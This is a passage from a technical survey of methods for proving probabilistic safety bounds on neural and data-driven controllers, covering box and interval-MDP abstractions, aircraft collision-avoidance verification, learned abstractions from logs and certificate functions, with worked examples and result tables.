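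Like the taxiing model, this one assumes that the detector's output depends only on the modelled state, not on earlier misses. *The missing link* (2021), a study of how to argue that a car's perception is safe, treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent from image to image, but not those caused by reflections from an oncoming car, because the reflections persist. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated driving behind another vehicle and found that a higher detection rate prevented more collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

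The intervals give some protection, because the worst case can use the lowest detection probability at every step. In the 2-metre bin above, this raises the chance of a miss at each step from 50% to 66%. If the detector misses an obstacle nine times out of ten after the first miss, that 90% miss probability is still outside the interval. As with TaxiNet, the intervals are also too narrow if many of the 181,000 data points are nearly identical images.

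## Cart-pole, pendulum and collision avoidance: enclosing everything a neural controller might do

The emergency-braking car followed two simple thresholds, so it was easy to work out what it would do anywhere in a cell. When a neural network makes the decisions, one cell may contain states where the network pushes left and states where it pushes right, and no simple formula gives the border between them. Bacci and Parker's 2020 method computes this border, then builds an MDP that includes everything the network could do from any state in the cell.

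### Following a box through the network and the physics

The method requires known, deterministic physics. A function E(s, a) gives the one state that follows when action a takes effect in state s. All the randomness comes from faulty actuators. An action might fail to execute, or it might "stick" and execute twice.

Each abstract state is a box, with one interval for each variable, such as an angle between 1 and 2 degrees and an angular speed between 0 and 5 degrees per second. To find out where in the box the network chooses a given action, the program adds a layer to the network. The layer's output is negative where the network chooses that action and positive elsewhere. The program then computes lower and upper bounds on this output over the whole box. The network takes the action throughout the box if the upper bound is negative, and nowhere in the box if the lower bound is positive.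 Otherwise, the program cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half.

The program gets these bounds quickly by replacing the bends in the network's neurons with straight lines above and below them. The bounds are therefore a little too wide, and the program sometimes cuts a box that it could have left whole. The extra cuts take time, but the result is still correct.

The program then models the physics with *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2 and v between 3 and 5, then x + v lies between 4 and 7. For each sub-box and each thing the actuator might do, the program computes a new box that contains every state the system could reach. These boxes become further states of the MDP, and the program repeats the procedure until it reaches the horizon. If a box contains even one failure state, the whole box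 counts as failed.

### One box with a 10% fault rate

Suppose a car's only state variable is the gap to the car ahead. The gap shrinks by 2 metres per step while the car coasts and grows by 1 metre when the brakes work. The network brakes whenever the gap is below 5 metres, but the brakes fail 10% of the time, and the gap then shrinks by 2 metres. A gap of less than half a metre is a failure. The analyst wants to know the risk of failure within two steps for a box of gaps between 4 and 6 metres.

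1. The network brakes in the lower half of the box and coasts in the upper half, so the program splits it into 4–5 and 5–6. The MDP has one choice for each part.
2. From 4–5, the brakes work with probability 0.9, which leads to the box 5–6, and fail with probability 0.1, which leads to 2–3.
3. From 5–6, the car coasts to 3–4 whether or not the brakes are working.
4. In the second step, a car in 2–3 brakes again, and a failure takes it to 0–1. This box contains gaps below half a metre, so it counts as failed. The boxes 3–4 and 5–6 can't lead to a failure in one step.

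The risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the first choice and 0 for the second, so the model assigns the whole starting box the maximum, 0.01.

This bound is exact for a car that starts at 4.2 metres, because two brake failures leave it with a gap of 0.2 metres. A car that starts at 4.8 metres has 0.8 metres left after two failures, so its true risk is zero. The bound is therefore correct for the lowest quarter of the box and too high for the rest. Bacci and Parker refine the model by splitting any starting box whose bound exceeds a chosen threshold and repeating the calculation for the pieces. Here, two rounds of halving would show that every gap from 4.5 to 6 metres is safe for two steps.

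### Why the maximum is an upper bound

Let R_k(s) be the true risk within k steps from the concrete state s, and let V_k(B) be the maximum risk that the MDP gives for the box B. The proof shows by induction on k that R_k(s) ≤ V_k(B) whenever s lies in B.

With no steps left, the true risk is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. If s is a failure state, the box containing it also counts as failed, so the claim holds. Now suppose that it holds for k − 1 steps. The state s lies in one of the sub-boxes of B, say C, and a scheduler is free to choose C. The real system and the model then face the same possible faults with the same probabilities p_w, where w is what the actuator actually does. The real system moves to E(s, w), which lies inside the box Ê(C, w) that interval arithmetic produced. Therefore

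R_k(s) = Σ p_w · R_{k−1}(E(s, w)) ≤ Σ p_w · V_{k−1}(Ê(C, w)) ≤ V_k(B).

The first inequality follows from applying the claim for k − 1 steps to each possible outcome. The second holds because V_k(B) is the maximum over all sub-boxes, including C.

The proof relies on the fault model as well as the physics. If an actuator that has stuck once is likely to stick again, the real probabilities differ from the p_w in the formula, and the true risk can exceed the bound.

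### Two meanings of a choice

Xie and colleagues' Mosaic also produces an MDP with choices, but its maximum is not an upper bound on the true risk. In Mosaic, each choice is a rounded controller output, and its probabilities are averages over the recorded states in the cell where the controller gave that output. In the Bacci–Parker method, each choice is a part of the box, and its probabilities are fault rates, which are the same for every state in that part.

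In the braking-car example, suppose Mosaic had a cell for gaps of 2–3 metres, and the recorded gaps were spread evenly over it. The brakes fail in 10% of the recorded steps, and half of these failures leave a gap below half a metre. Mosaic would therefore give a 5% chance of moving to an unsafe cell, but the true risk is 10% for a car at 2.2 metres and zero for one at 2.8. The network brakes everywhere in this cell, so a scheduler has only one action to choose and cannot raise the 5% to 10%. The Bacci–Parker model gives 10%, which is correct for the first car and too high for the second.

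The bound can also be much too high, because a scheduler may choose a sequence of positions that no real car could follow, as in the earlier example of two positions in one cell.

### Seven steps of cart-pole and pendulum

Bacci and Parker tested the method on two standard control problems. In the pendulum problem, the controller applies a force to the left or right to keep a pole upright on a pivot, and the state consists of the pole's angle and angular speed. In the cart-pole problem, the pole stands on a cart that moves left or right, so the state also includes the cart's position and speed. Each network had three layers of 64 neurons. They trained the networks with the faults switched on, so every action had a 20% chance of sticking.

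Both analyses covered seven steps. The pendulum's MDP had up to about 160,000 states, and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. The cart-pole's had up to about 75,000. The pendulum analysis took about 50 minutes and the cart-pole analysis about 30. Bacci and Parker present the bounds as maps and charts rather than single numbers. For the pendulum, part of the starting region has a bound of zero, and refinement revealed more such areas. For the cart-pole, large parts of the starting region have bounds close to zero.

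A bound of zero means that no pattern of faults leads to a failure within seven steps, because every pattern has some chance of occurring, even seven stuck actions in a row (0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000). The result would therefore hold at any other fault rate too.

The maps don't show how far the non-zero bounds lie above the true risks. This would have been easy to check. There are only 2⁷ = 128 patterns of faults from a single starting state, so a computer can find the exact risk by following them all, which takes 127 runs of the network. Doing this for a few hundred random starting states in each box would have given a good idea of how loose the bounds were. Bacci and Parker mention that the risk from one state can be computed this way, but they report no comparison with their bounds, and they leave lower bounds to future work.

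### Controllers that choose at random

Some neural controllers output a probability for each action and sample an action from those probabilities. Bacci and Parker (2022) extended their method to these controllers in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The original proof requires the probabilities to be the same throughout each sub-box, but a randomising network might accelerate with probability 0.40 in one state and 0.43 in the next state over. Cutting the box more finely cannot remove all of this variation, so the extended method gives each transition a range of probabilities, which makes the model an interval MDP.

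To find these ranges, an exact optimisation program computes the lowest and highest score that the network's last layer can give each action in a sub-box. An action's highest probability is then calculated from its own highest score and the lowest scores of the other actions. The formula in the paper uses one minus the lowest score instead of the lowest score. This is presumably a misprint, because it can give an upper bound below the true value. For example, if one action can score as high as 3 and the only other action can score as low as −1, the first action's probability can reach 0.98, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.73.

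The program keeps cutting a sub-box until no action's probability varies by more than a set amount within any piece. Since the exact optimisation is slow, the program first runs the network at 1,000 random points and cuts straight away if the probabilities there differ too much. It can also use octagons, which have diagonal sides as well as upright ones. As a shortcut, it can merge a new shape into an earlier one that contains it.

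The table shows some of the results. The bouncing-ball controller hits a ball with a paddle to keep it bouncing. The cruise controller has to stay behind a car that drives at a constant speed.

| System and horizon | Allowed variation | Shape | Merging | States | Minutes | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 steps | 0.1 | Boxes | Yes | 7,796 | 30 | 0.63 |
| Ball, 20 steps | 0.1 | Boxes | No | 23,337 | 91 | 0.006 |
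| Ball, 20 steps | 0.1 | Octagons | Yes | 6,273 | 33 | 0 |
| Cruise, 7 steps | 0.5 | Boxes | Yes | 3,776 | 29 | 0.62 |
| Cruise, 7 steps | 0.33 | Boxes | Yes | 10,702 | 85 | 0.084 |
| Cruise, 7 steps | 0.33 | Octagons | No | 16,899 | 152 | 0.031 |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | 0.5 | Boxes | Yes | 14,726 | 71 | 0.057 |

The analysis with octagons proves that the ball never stops within 20 steps, so the 0.63 from the merged boxes is entirely an artefact of the model. The bounds for cruise control are all valid too, so the true risk is at most the lowest of them, 0.031, and could be far lower. More general shapes, with sides fitted to the network's decision boundaries, did no better than octagons. Bacci and Parker suspect that these shapes grouped states too broadly and so overlapped the unsafe region.

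The horizons are very short, though most were the longest that Bacci and Parker could complete in the three hours they allowed per analysis. In the cruise-control problem, the follower starts 3 to 10 metres behind a car that drives at 28 metres per second. The follower's speed is between 26 and 32 metres per second, and it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. A follower that starts 3 metres behind at 32 metres per second would, even under full braking, gain 8 metres on the other car before matching its speed, so it will crash within about 0.84 seconds whatever the network does. If the starting region includes this combination, a bound of 0.031 is possible only because the seven steps end before the crash.

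### Climb and descend advisories for two aircraft

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, reached a horizon of 40 steps on a more realistic problem, aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots about other aircraft and tell them to climb or descend. It looks up its advice in a very large table, but researchers have shown that neural networks can replace such a table using a thousandth of the storage. Katz and colleagues analysed open-source networks loosely modelled on this system.

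The networks take four numbers: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the time until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The nine possible advisories range from "clear of conflict" to a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute, and each previous advisory has its own network. Each network has five layers of 25 neurons. In the model, a near mid-air collision occurs if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when that time reaches zero.

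The model's randomness comes from how the aircraft move. The pilot responds to an advisory one second late, and 20% of the time the pilot's aircraft accelerates in the opposite direction. The other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, with equal probability.

The program starts with a single cell that covers all the states. ReluVal, a tool for verifying neural networks, finds every advisory that the network might issue somewhere in the cell. If there is more than one, the program splits the cell and checks the smaller cells, until each cell has a single advisory or reaches a minimum size. To save time, it first evaluates the network at the corners of each cell, and if the advisories there differ, it splits the cell without calling ReluVal. The procedure took 11 minutes for the full problem. Katz and colleagues estimate that checking a uniform grid of the smallest cells would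 have taken more than four hours.

The risk V(c) of a cell c then follows from a pessimistic version of the usual backward computation:

V(c) = max over a in A_c of Σ p_i · (max over c′ in C_i of V(c′)).

A_c is the set of advisories possible in the cell, p_i is the probability of the i-th way the aircraft might accelerate, and C_i is the set of cells they might then reach. The first maximum takes the worst advisory in A_c, and the second assigns all of p_i to the most dangerous cell in C_i. The choices represent ignorance of where in the cell the aircraft are, as in the Bacci–Parker method, even though they are named after advisories, as Mosaic's are named after controller outputs. The result is therefore an upper bound.

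Keeping each p_i whole, rather than splitting it into a separate interval for each cell, also gives a tighter bound than an interval MDP would. Suppose an aircraft will reach cell A or B with probability 0.2 and cell C or D with probability 0.8, but nobody knows which cell within each pair. An interval MDP records only that A and B each have a probability between 0 and 0.2, and C and D each have one between 0 and 0.8. It therefore allows A and B to receive 0.2 each, a total of 0.4, which is twice the true figure. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) proves that models which assign a fixed probability to a group of cells, and then allow the worst choice within the group, give tighter guarantees than interval MDPs on the same cells. The paper is about designing controllers for systems with known noise, but the arithmetic is the same for checking a finished controller.

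### How errors build up from step to step

Moving to the worst cell within reach can greatly exaggerate a small movement. Suppose the cells are 50 feet tall and the vertical distance between two aircraft shrinks by 1 foot per second. From the cell for 1,000 to 1,050 feet, the aircraft could be 999 to 1,049 feet apart one second later. This range extends 1 foot into the next cell down, so the model moves the aircraft to that cell, and it moves them down one more cell each second after that. Within 20 seconds, the model predicts a collision, although the real aircraft are still at least 980 feet apart. With 5-foot cells, the model would still have them about 900 feet apart. Each step can add an error of up to one cell height.

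Katz and colleagues saw this effect in a simpler version of the problem, in which the other aircraft descends at a fixed 90 feet per second. When they ran the analysis with 40 seconds to go and no further splitting, the bound on the risk was 1, which is useless. They then let the program split a cell during the backward computation if the risks of the cells that one outcome might reach differed by more than a threshold, or if the risks of the possible advisories differed too much.

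| Splitting during the computation | Cells | Seconds | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| By next cells, threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| By next cells, threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| By next cells, threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| By next cells and advisories, both 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Nearly all the looseness in the bound came from uncertainty about which cell the system would enter next. The second rule lowered the bound by only 12% and took four times as long, perhaps because the first stage had already separated most of the advisories. The largest of these models has about 5% as many cells as a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

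Bacci and Parker's boxes don't have to fit a fixed grid, so they avoid the jumps from cell to cell, but they still grow when the states they enclose rotate. On a chart of a freely swinging pendulum's angle and speed, in suitable units, the state moves around a circle. If a square of states turns by 10 degrees per step, it keeps its size, but an upright square that encloses it has to be 16% wider. The program then follows this larger square, so the next one has to be larger still. After 7 steps the enclosing square is 2.8 times as wide as the real one, and after 20 steps it is 19 times as wide. A regular octagon fits more closely and grows by less than 6% per step, so it reaches 1.5 times its original width after 7 steps and 3 times after 20. This may be part of the reason octagons did so well for the bouncing ball.

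Cutting the boxes keeps them small but multiplies their number. If the network's decisions split each box in two and each part has two possible fault outcomes, the number of new boxes quadruples at every step, reaching about 16,000 at the seventh and 268 million at the fourteenth. Marzari and colleagues describe the same trade-off in methods that track sets of reachable states without probabilities.

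### Ten days for a bound of 6%

For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved that the risk is below 0.0605 for every possible situation with 40 seconds to go. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores, and they expect more computing time would lower the bound. The figure comes from an extreme case in which the pilot's own aircraft descends at nearly 6,000 feet per minute towards another that is also descending fast. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

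They compared these bounds with two estimates that have no guarantee, one from simulating 1,000 encounters from each of various starting points and the other from a similar calculation for the lookup table that the networks replace. For level flight, the bound was never below either estimate and followed both closely as the time to the encounter increased. This is much better evidence of tightness than Bacci and Parker gave for the cart-pole and pendulum, but it concerns only the mathematical model, since the simulations used the same assumptions about how pilots respond. The analysis also exposed an error in how the developers had generated the networks, which Katz and colleagues say would otherwise have been easy to overlook.

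The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of inputs, since splitting each cell in half along all four continuous variables can produce 16 times as many cells. Katz and colleagues therefore rule out controllers that work directly from images.

Smaller cells don't always lower the bound, either. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) gives an example with a random delay of up to 4 seconds. With the intervals 0–2 and 2–4, the model's maximum probability of the event in question is 1/2. With 0–1, 1–3 and 3–4, it rises to 3/4, even though there are more intervals and none is longer than before. This happens because the interval 1–3 crosses the old border at 2. The paper suggests, without proof, that refinement would never make the bound worse if it kept all the old borders. Katz and colleagues' program keeps them because it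 only cuts existing cells.

### Running the network in every state

Enclosing is unnecessary if the environment is already a finite MDP, because each state is a single point. An analyst can run the network in the starting state, add the states that might follow, run it in each of those, and continue until no new states appear. The result is a Markov chain, which gives one probability instead of a range. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) does this for controllers that choose actions at random. If the network picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, the chain moves there by way of "up" with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

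The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. It also needs no fixed horizon. One of Gross and Spieker's networks plays a climbing game and has two layers of 1,024 neurons. The chain had 40,960 states and took 22 minutes to build and check. The computed probability that a falling object eventually hits the climber was 1. An earlier version of the method, which followed only the most probable action in each state, gave 0. Actions that a controller rarely takes can therefore determine the result, at least when there is no time limit.

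*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the same approach to a neural network that schedules maintenance for three bridges. Under the network's schedule, the probability of a safety violation over 20 years is 3.5%, compared with 0% under the best possible schedule. The 3.5% figure is exact for the MDP, apart from a small numerical error, but the bridges' deterioration rates are artificial. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses this kind of chain to check controllers that language models wrote.

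An engineer could apply this to the cart-pole only after dividing its positions and speeds into a finite number of cells. The chain would then model the divided system exactly, but merging different states into one cell would reintroduce errors.

### Guarantees without step-by-step boxes

Several recent methods avoid the build-up of errors by not following boxes through time. One approach is to look for a *certificate*, a function that assigns a non-negative number to every state. The number is at most 1 in the starting states and at least β in the unsafe ones, and it never rises on average as the system runs. Such a number has at most a 1/β chance of ever reaching β, so if β is 100, the system avoids the unsafe states with a probability of at least 99%.

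*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a second neural network as the certificate for systems that change continuously and randomly. It trains the controller and the certificate together because a separately trained controller is often not safe enough to certify. The certificate guarantees that the system will reach a goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β.

The condition on the average concerns only the next step, so errors can't build up over a long run. But it must hold in every state, and checking that can require dividing the states into cells again. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) checks the condition at a finite number of points and uses a limit on how fast the function can change to cover the states in between. Gracia and Lahijanian consider certificates of this general kind more conservative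 than models built from cells.

Sampling takes even less computation. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) draws random starting states and disturbances, and derives a statistical guarantee for runs of a fixed length. By the same calculation as for test drives, 3,000 independent runs without a violation would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of such runs are unsafe. But this figure is an average over the starting region. Every run from a corner that makes up 0.05% of the region could fail, and 3,000 runs would miss that corner more than a fifth of the time. Bacci and Parker's bounds hold for every starting state.

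Better software has also made interval MDPs easier to use. Bacci and Parker had to use an extended version of PRISM in 2022, but *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates support for interval MDPs in the standard model checker Storm. It is still hard to tell which method gives the tightest bounds because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, there are no standard benchmarks for whole runs.

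Controllers with memory remain difficult to analyse. A recurrent network's decision depends on what it has observed so far, so a box would have to enclose its internal memory as well as the physical state. Such a box would include many memories that never occur in practice. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) trains a classifier to recognise the memories that can occur. It then estimates, with a stated margin of error, how often these lead to an undesired action for a given observation. The estimate covers single decisions, so it doesn't yet give the probability of an accident over a whole run.

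## Robots with unknown dynamics: probability bounds from recorded transitions

The Bacci–Parker method and the collision-avoidance analysis both need equations of motion and a probability for every disturbance. An engineer with a robot on an unfamiliar surface may have only a log of the robot's position, the command it received and its position one step later. Mosaic calculates proportions from a similar log, without a guarantee. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for building an interval MDP from such a log, with probability intervals that hold for every state in a cell. Earlier methods of this kind needed separate samples of the noise or of the noise-free motion, which a real robot's log doesn't contain.

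### From a log to an interval

Besides the log, the method requires a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how far apart two states can be after one step, relative to their distance before it. If two robots start a distance d apart, receive the same command and are subject to the same noise, they end the step at most L × d apart.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor divided into 1-metre cells, and L is 1. One recorded transition takes it from 3.4 to 4.7 metres. No point in the starting cell is more than 0.6 metres from 3.4, so a robot anywhere in that cell would have finished between 4.1 and 5.3 metres under the same noise. The program replaces the recorded successor with this range. For each possible next cell, it counts the ranges that lie entirely inside the cell and the ranges that at least touch it. The range from 4.1 to 5.3 touches two cells but lies entirely inside neither.

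These counts give a lower and an upper bound. Let F(v) be the set of places that robots starting anywhere in the cell would reach under the noise v. Then for every state x in the cell,

P(F(v) lies inside the target) ≤ P(x moves to the target) ≤ P(F(v) touches the target).

Neither outer probability depends on x. The recorded ranges may be wider than F(v), which can only lower the first count and raise the second, so the bounds remain valid.

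The last step adds Clopper–Pearson margins to account for the limited data, as in the braking model. Suppose that, of 1,000 ranges, 700 lie inside the target and 900 touch it. With an allowed error probability of 5 in a million, the interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.94. Unlimited data would narrow it only to 0.70–0.90, and narrowing it further would require smaller cells.

In the corridor, a robot that starts exactly in the middle of a cell produces a range as wide as the cell, and any other start produces a wider one. Almost no range fits inside a cell, so almost every lower bound is zero. Dividing each starting cell into three parts shrinks the ranges to between 0.33 and 0.67 metres, and many then fit inside a cell. Nazeri and colleagues do this without adding states to the model. They compute an interval for each part, then give the whole cell the smallest lower bound and the largest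 upper bound.

They tested the method on a simulated car that has to reach a parking space without hitting obstacles. The guarantees were vacuous with undivided cells but useful when each cell was divided into four or nine parts. The model had only 144 cells, but it took 72 minutes to build and used 200 million recorded transitions. With nine parts per cell and 121 possible commands, that is about 1,300 transitions for each pairing of a part with a command.

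The stated 95% confidence for the whole model is doubtful. Nazeri and colleagues divided the 5% error allowance by 10,000 to cover the model's 8,199 transitions. But the program also used the same data to pick commands from the 121 candidates, favouring those with the best bounds, and the division doesn't account for the rejected candidates.

### The worst case for two commands

In the earlier example with the cells "near", "crash" and "far", the program computed a risk, but there were no commands to choose between. When a robot can choose, the program computes the worst case for each command and picks the command whose worst case is best. Suppose a robot may next reach its goal, stay in the corridor or fall into a pit, and that its guaranteed chances of success from those three states are 1, 0.8 and 0.

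| Command | Goal | Corridor | Pit | Worst-case success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.40 | 0.02–0.15 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Slow | 0.20–0.50 | 0.45–0.75 | 0–0.05 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

If the spare probability goes to the pit first and then to the corridor, as in the earlier example, the worst case for "fast" is 0.50 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.78. For "slow" it is 0.20 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.80. The program therefore chooses "slow", even though "fast" has the higher best-case value.

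The program has to do this for every cell and re-sort the successors at every step because their values change. The software package *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) speeds this up by using graphics processors, which can work on many cells at once.

The calculation treats every interval separately, which can make the worst case too pessimistic. If a floor is either wet everywhere or dry everywhere, the true probabilities in different cells change together, but the interval MDP also allows a floor that is wet only where it does the most harm. Suilen and colleagues report that accounting for these links makes the problem NP-hard in general, while the version with separate intervals can be solved efficiently.

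### 160,000 successors or 80 entries

A robot on a flat floor needs at least four coordinates, two for position and two for velocity. Dividing each into 20 intervals gives 20⁴ = 160,000 cells, and every cell is a possible successor of every other under each command. The full table for one command has 25.6 billion entries with two bounds each. At 8 bytes per number, it takes about 410 gigabytes.

Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, estimate each coordinate separately. For a given cell and command, the model needs 4 × 20 = 80 entries instead of 160,000. The probability of reaching a particular cell is the product of four of these entries, one for each coordinate. The table for one command shrinks to about 205 megabytes. In general, with n coordinates and κ intervals for each, this *factored* model is smaller by a factor of κⁿ⁻¹/n,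 which is 2,000 here.

Factoring doesn't reduce the number of starting cells, so it only slows the growth in storage. With six coordinates, there would be 64 million starting cells with 120 entries each, and one command would again need more than 120 gigabytes.

The factored model also gives tighter bounds. In the full table, a recorded range counts as inside a cell only if it fits along all four axes at once, but in the factored model it has to fit along only one axis at a time. Unlikely combinations also get much smaller upper bounds. In the largest of the 2026 experiments, with 1,000 transitions per cell and command, an interval that no recorded range touched could have a probability of up to 2.4%, so landing in two such intervals at once has a probability of at most 0.024², or about 0.06%. In the full table, each untouched cell would have an upper bound of about 3%.

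### Five simulated systems

Nazeri and colleagues compared the factored method with the 2025 method on five systems that must reach a goal region. The double integrator is a mass that accelerates along a line. The pendulum and the mountain car don't have enough power to reach the goal directly, so they must build up momentum. The unicycle must avoid an obstacle, and the planar robot moves on a floor with friction. The table gives the guaranteed chance of success for different numbers of transitions per cell and command, with 95% overall confidence.

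| System | Coordinates | Cells | Memory in MB, full / factored | Guarantee from 1,000, full / factored | Guarantee from 25,000, full / factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 2,601 | 32 / 11 | 90.1% / 91.8% | 99.6% / 99.7% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 162 / 35 | 35.0% / 49.4% | 89.3% / 90.8% |
| Mountain car | 2 | 250,000 | 369 / 140 | 7.4% / 9.4% | 88.8% / 90.2% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 6,197 / 401 | 0.1% / 26.8% | 86.1% / 92.2% |
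| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | 80,202 / 3,393 | out of memory / 50.2% | out of memory / 86.8% |

The paper summarizes the gains as up to 25 percentage points in the guarantee and up to 23 times less memory. The guarantee improves most when data are scarce. For the unicycle, the gain falls from 27 points with 1,000 transitions to 6 with 25,000. The planar robot's memory shrinks by far less than the formula's factor of 6,750, probably because both programs compress their tables. The full model needs 80 gigabytes, so it ran out of memory on an 18-gigabyte laptop but would fit on a large server.

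The amount of data is a bigger obstacle than memory. The planar robot has nine commands, so recording 1,000 transitions for every pair of cell and command requires 7.3 billion transitions. At one second per step, a real robot would need about 230 years to record them, and 25,000 transitions per pair would take nearly 5,800 years. The experiments used simulators, and the method ignored their equations. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that methods of this type mainly suit simulators.

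The results also don't show how tight the guarantees are, because Nazeri and colleagues don't report the systems' actual success rates. A planar robot guaranteed to succeed at least 86.8% of the time might succeed almost every time.

### When the Lipschitz constant is too low

An engineer who knows the equations can derive the constant from them. Otherwise, the engineer has to estimate it from data, and Nazeri and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that such estimates need further assumptions about how smooth the motion is. Estimation is difficult because the steepest change may occur in a small area that the log hardly covers, such as the edge of a patch of ice. No finite constant exists where the motion jumps abruptly from one outcome to another, such as when a robot either catches on a doorstep or clears it.

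A constant L that is too low makes the guarantee wrong. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a part 0.4 metres long and finishes at 4.5 metres. With L = 1, the range is 4.3 to 4.7 metres, so the program counts every state in that part as moving to the cell from 4 to 5 metres. If the true constant is 3, states in that part could finish anywhere from 3.9 to 5.1 metres, so some could land outside the cell. More data would narrow the interval around a wrong value.

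### When one gust moves two coordinates

The factored method also assumes that noise is independent across coordinates. Suppose a gust pushes a robot one cell north and one cell east half of the time, and otherwise does nothing. Each coordinate shifts with probability 0.5, so the factored model gives a 25% chance that both shift, when the true chance is 50%. If there is a pit to the north-east, the model underestimates the risk of falling in by half. Intervals of 0.45–0.55 for each coordinate would raise the model's figure to about 30% at most. Nazeri and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities don't split into a product on the chosen grid, no factored model can contain them, however wide its intervals are.

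The benchmarks satisfy this assumption by design. The unicycle has noise only in its heading, and the planar robot only in its two positions. The double integrator has separate noise for position and speed, but a real push would affect both. A push that adds w metres per second over a one-second step also moves the mass by w/2 metres.

Nazeri and colleagues note that a change of coordinates can sometimes restore independence. For the push, the engineer could replace the position with the position minus half the speed, because the push does not change that quantity. But a wall at a fixed position would then cut diagonally across the cells.

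### Transitions that the data can't rule out

No finite log can rule out a transition, so every upper bound stays above zero. This matters most for a robot that has to stay safe for a long time. Suppose the robot becomes unsafe when it leaves a room on one side, and no recorded range touched the area outside. The planar robot's figures for 1,000 transitions still allow a 2.4% chance of leaving at every step in the worst case, so the guaranteed probability of staying inside for 100 steps is only 9%. With 25,000 transitions, it is 91%. The guaranteed probability of staying inside forever is zero with any amount of data, even if the real robot never leaves. Nazeri and colleagues suggest adding a known limit on the size of the noise, which would let the program exclude distant cells.

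Many of these intervals also have a lower bound of zero, so the worst case can remove a transition altogether, such as the only way out of a corner. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval MDP with such intervals "unstable". They show that checking an unstable model against a requirement on endless runs, such as returning to a charger again and again, means solving a game against an opponent who sets the probabilities. Ordinary MDP methods are enough to set up the problem if every possible transition has a lower bound above zero.

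### Checking a neural controller that already exists

These methods mostly design controllers in the form of lookup tables. The robot finds the cell it is in and carries out the command stored there. To check an existing controller instead, an engineer must fix its command in each cell, which Samari and colleagues note turns the interval MDP into an interval Markov chain. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes how to compute lower and upper bounds for one fixed policy on a model with intervals.

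A neural network may issue different commands within one cell, however. The engineer could make the robot use the network's command for the centre of the cell everywhere in it, but the guarantee would then apply only to this simplified controller. To check the original, the engineer could record transitions with the network in control and treat robot and network together as the unknown system. The Lipschitz constant is then at most

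L_X + L_U × L_N,

where L_X and L_U limit the effects of the state and the command on the next state, and L_N limits how fast the network's command changes with the state. If L_X and L_U are both 1 and L_N is 20, the constant is 21, and the recorded ranges become 21 times as wide as with a constant of 1.

A network that switches abruptly between "left" and "right" has no finite L_N. The engineer could instead find every command the network issues within the cell, as Katz and colleagues did for aircraft, and use the one with the highest risk.

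### Proving safety without a grid

Some researchers prefer to avoid cells. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) argues for using certificates, the functions described earlier whose values limit the risk, to avoid the growth of finite models. However, Abate also co-authored both papers on learning interval MDPs.

Suppose a controller holds a robot at a target position on a line. At each step it removes 20% of the robot's deviation x, and zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres is added. The certificate is x². Its average after one step is 0.64x² + 0.01, so the average rises by at most 0.01 per step. If the robot starts within 0.1 metres of its target, the average after 100 steps is at most 0.01 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.01. Since x² is never negative, the probability that it is 4 or more, which means the robot is at least 2 metres off,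 is at most 1.01/4, or about 25%. The same bound holds if the robot stops when it first reaches 2 metres, so it applies to the chance of getting that far off at any point in the 100 steps.

Using x⁴ instead gives a bound of 0.6% for the same robot, if the noise is normally distributed. The calculation needs no cells, and the same reasoning works with many coordinates. But it requires the equation of motion and facts about the noise, and the bound depends heavily on the choice of function.

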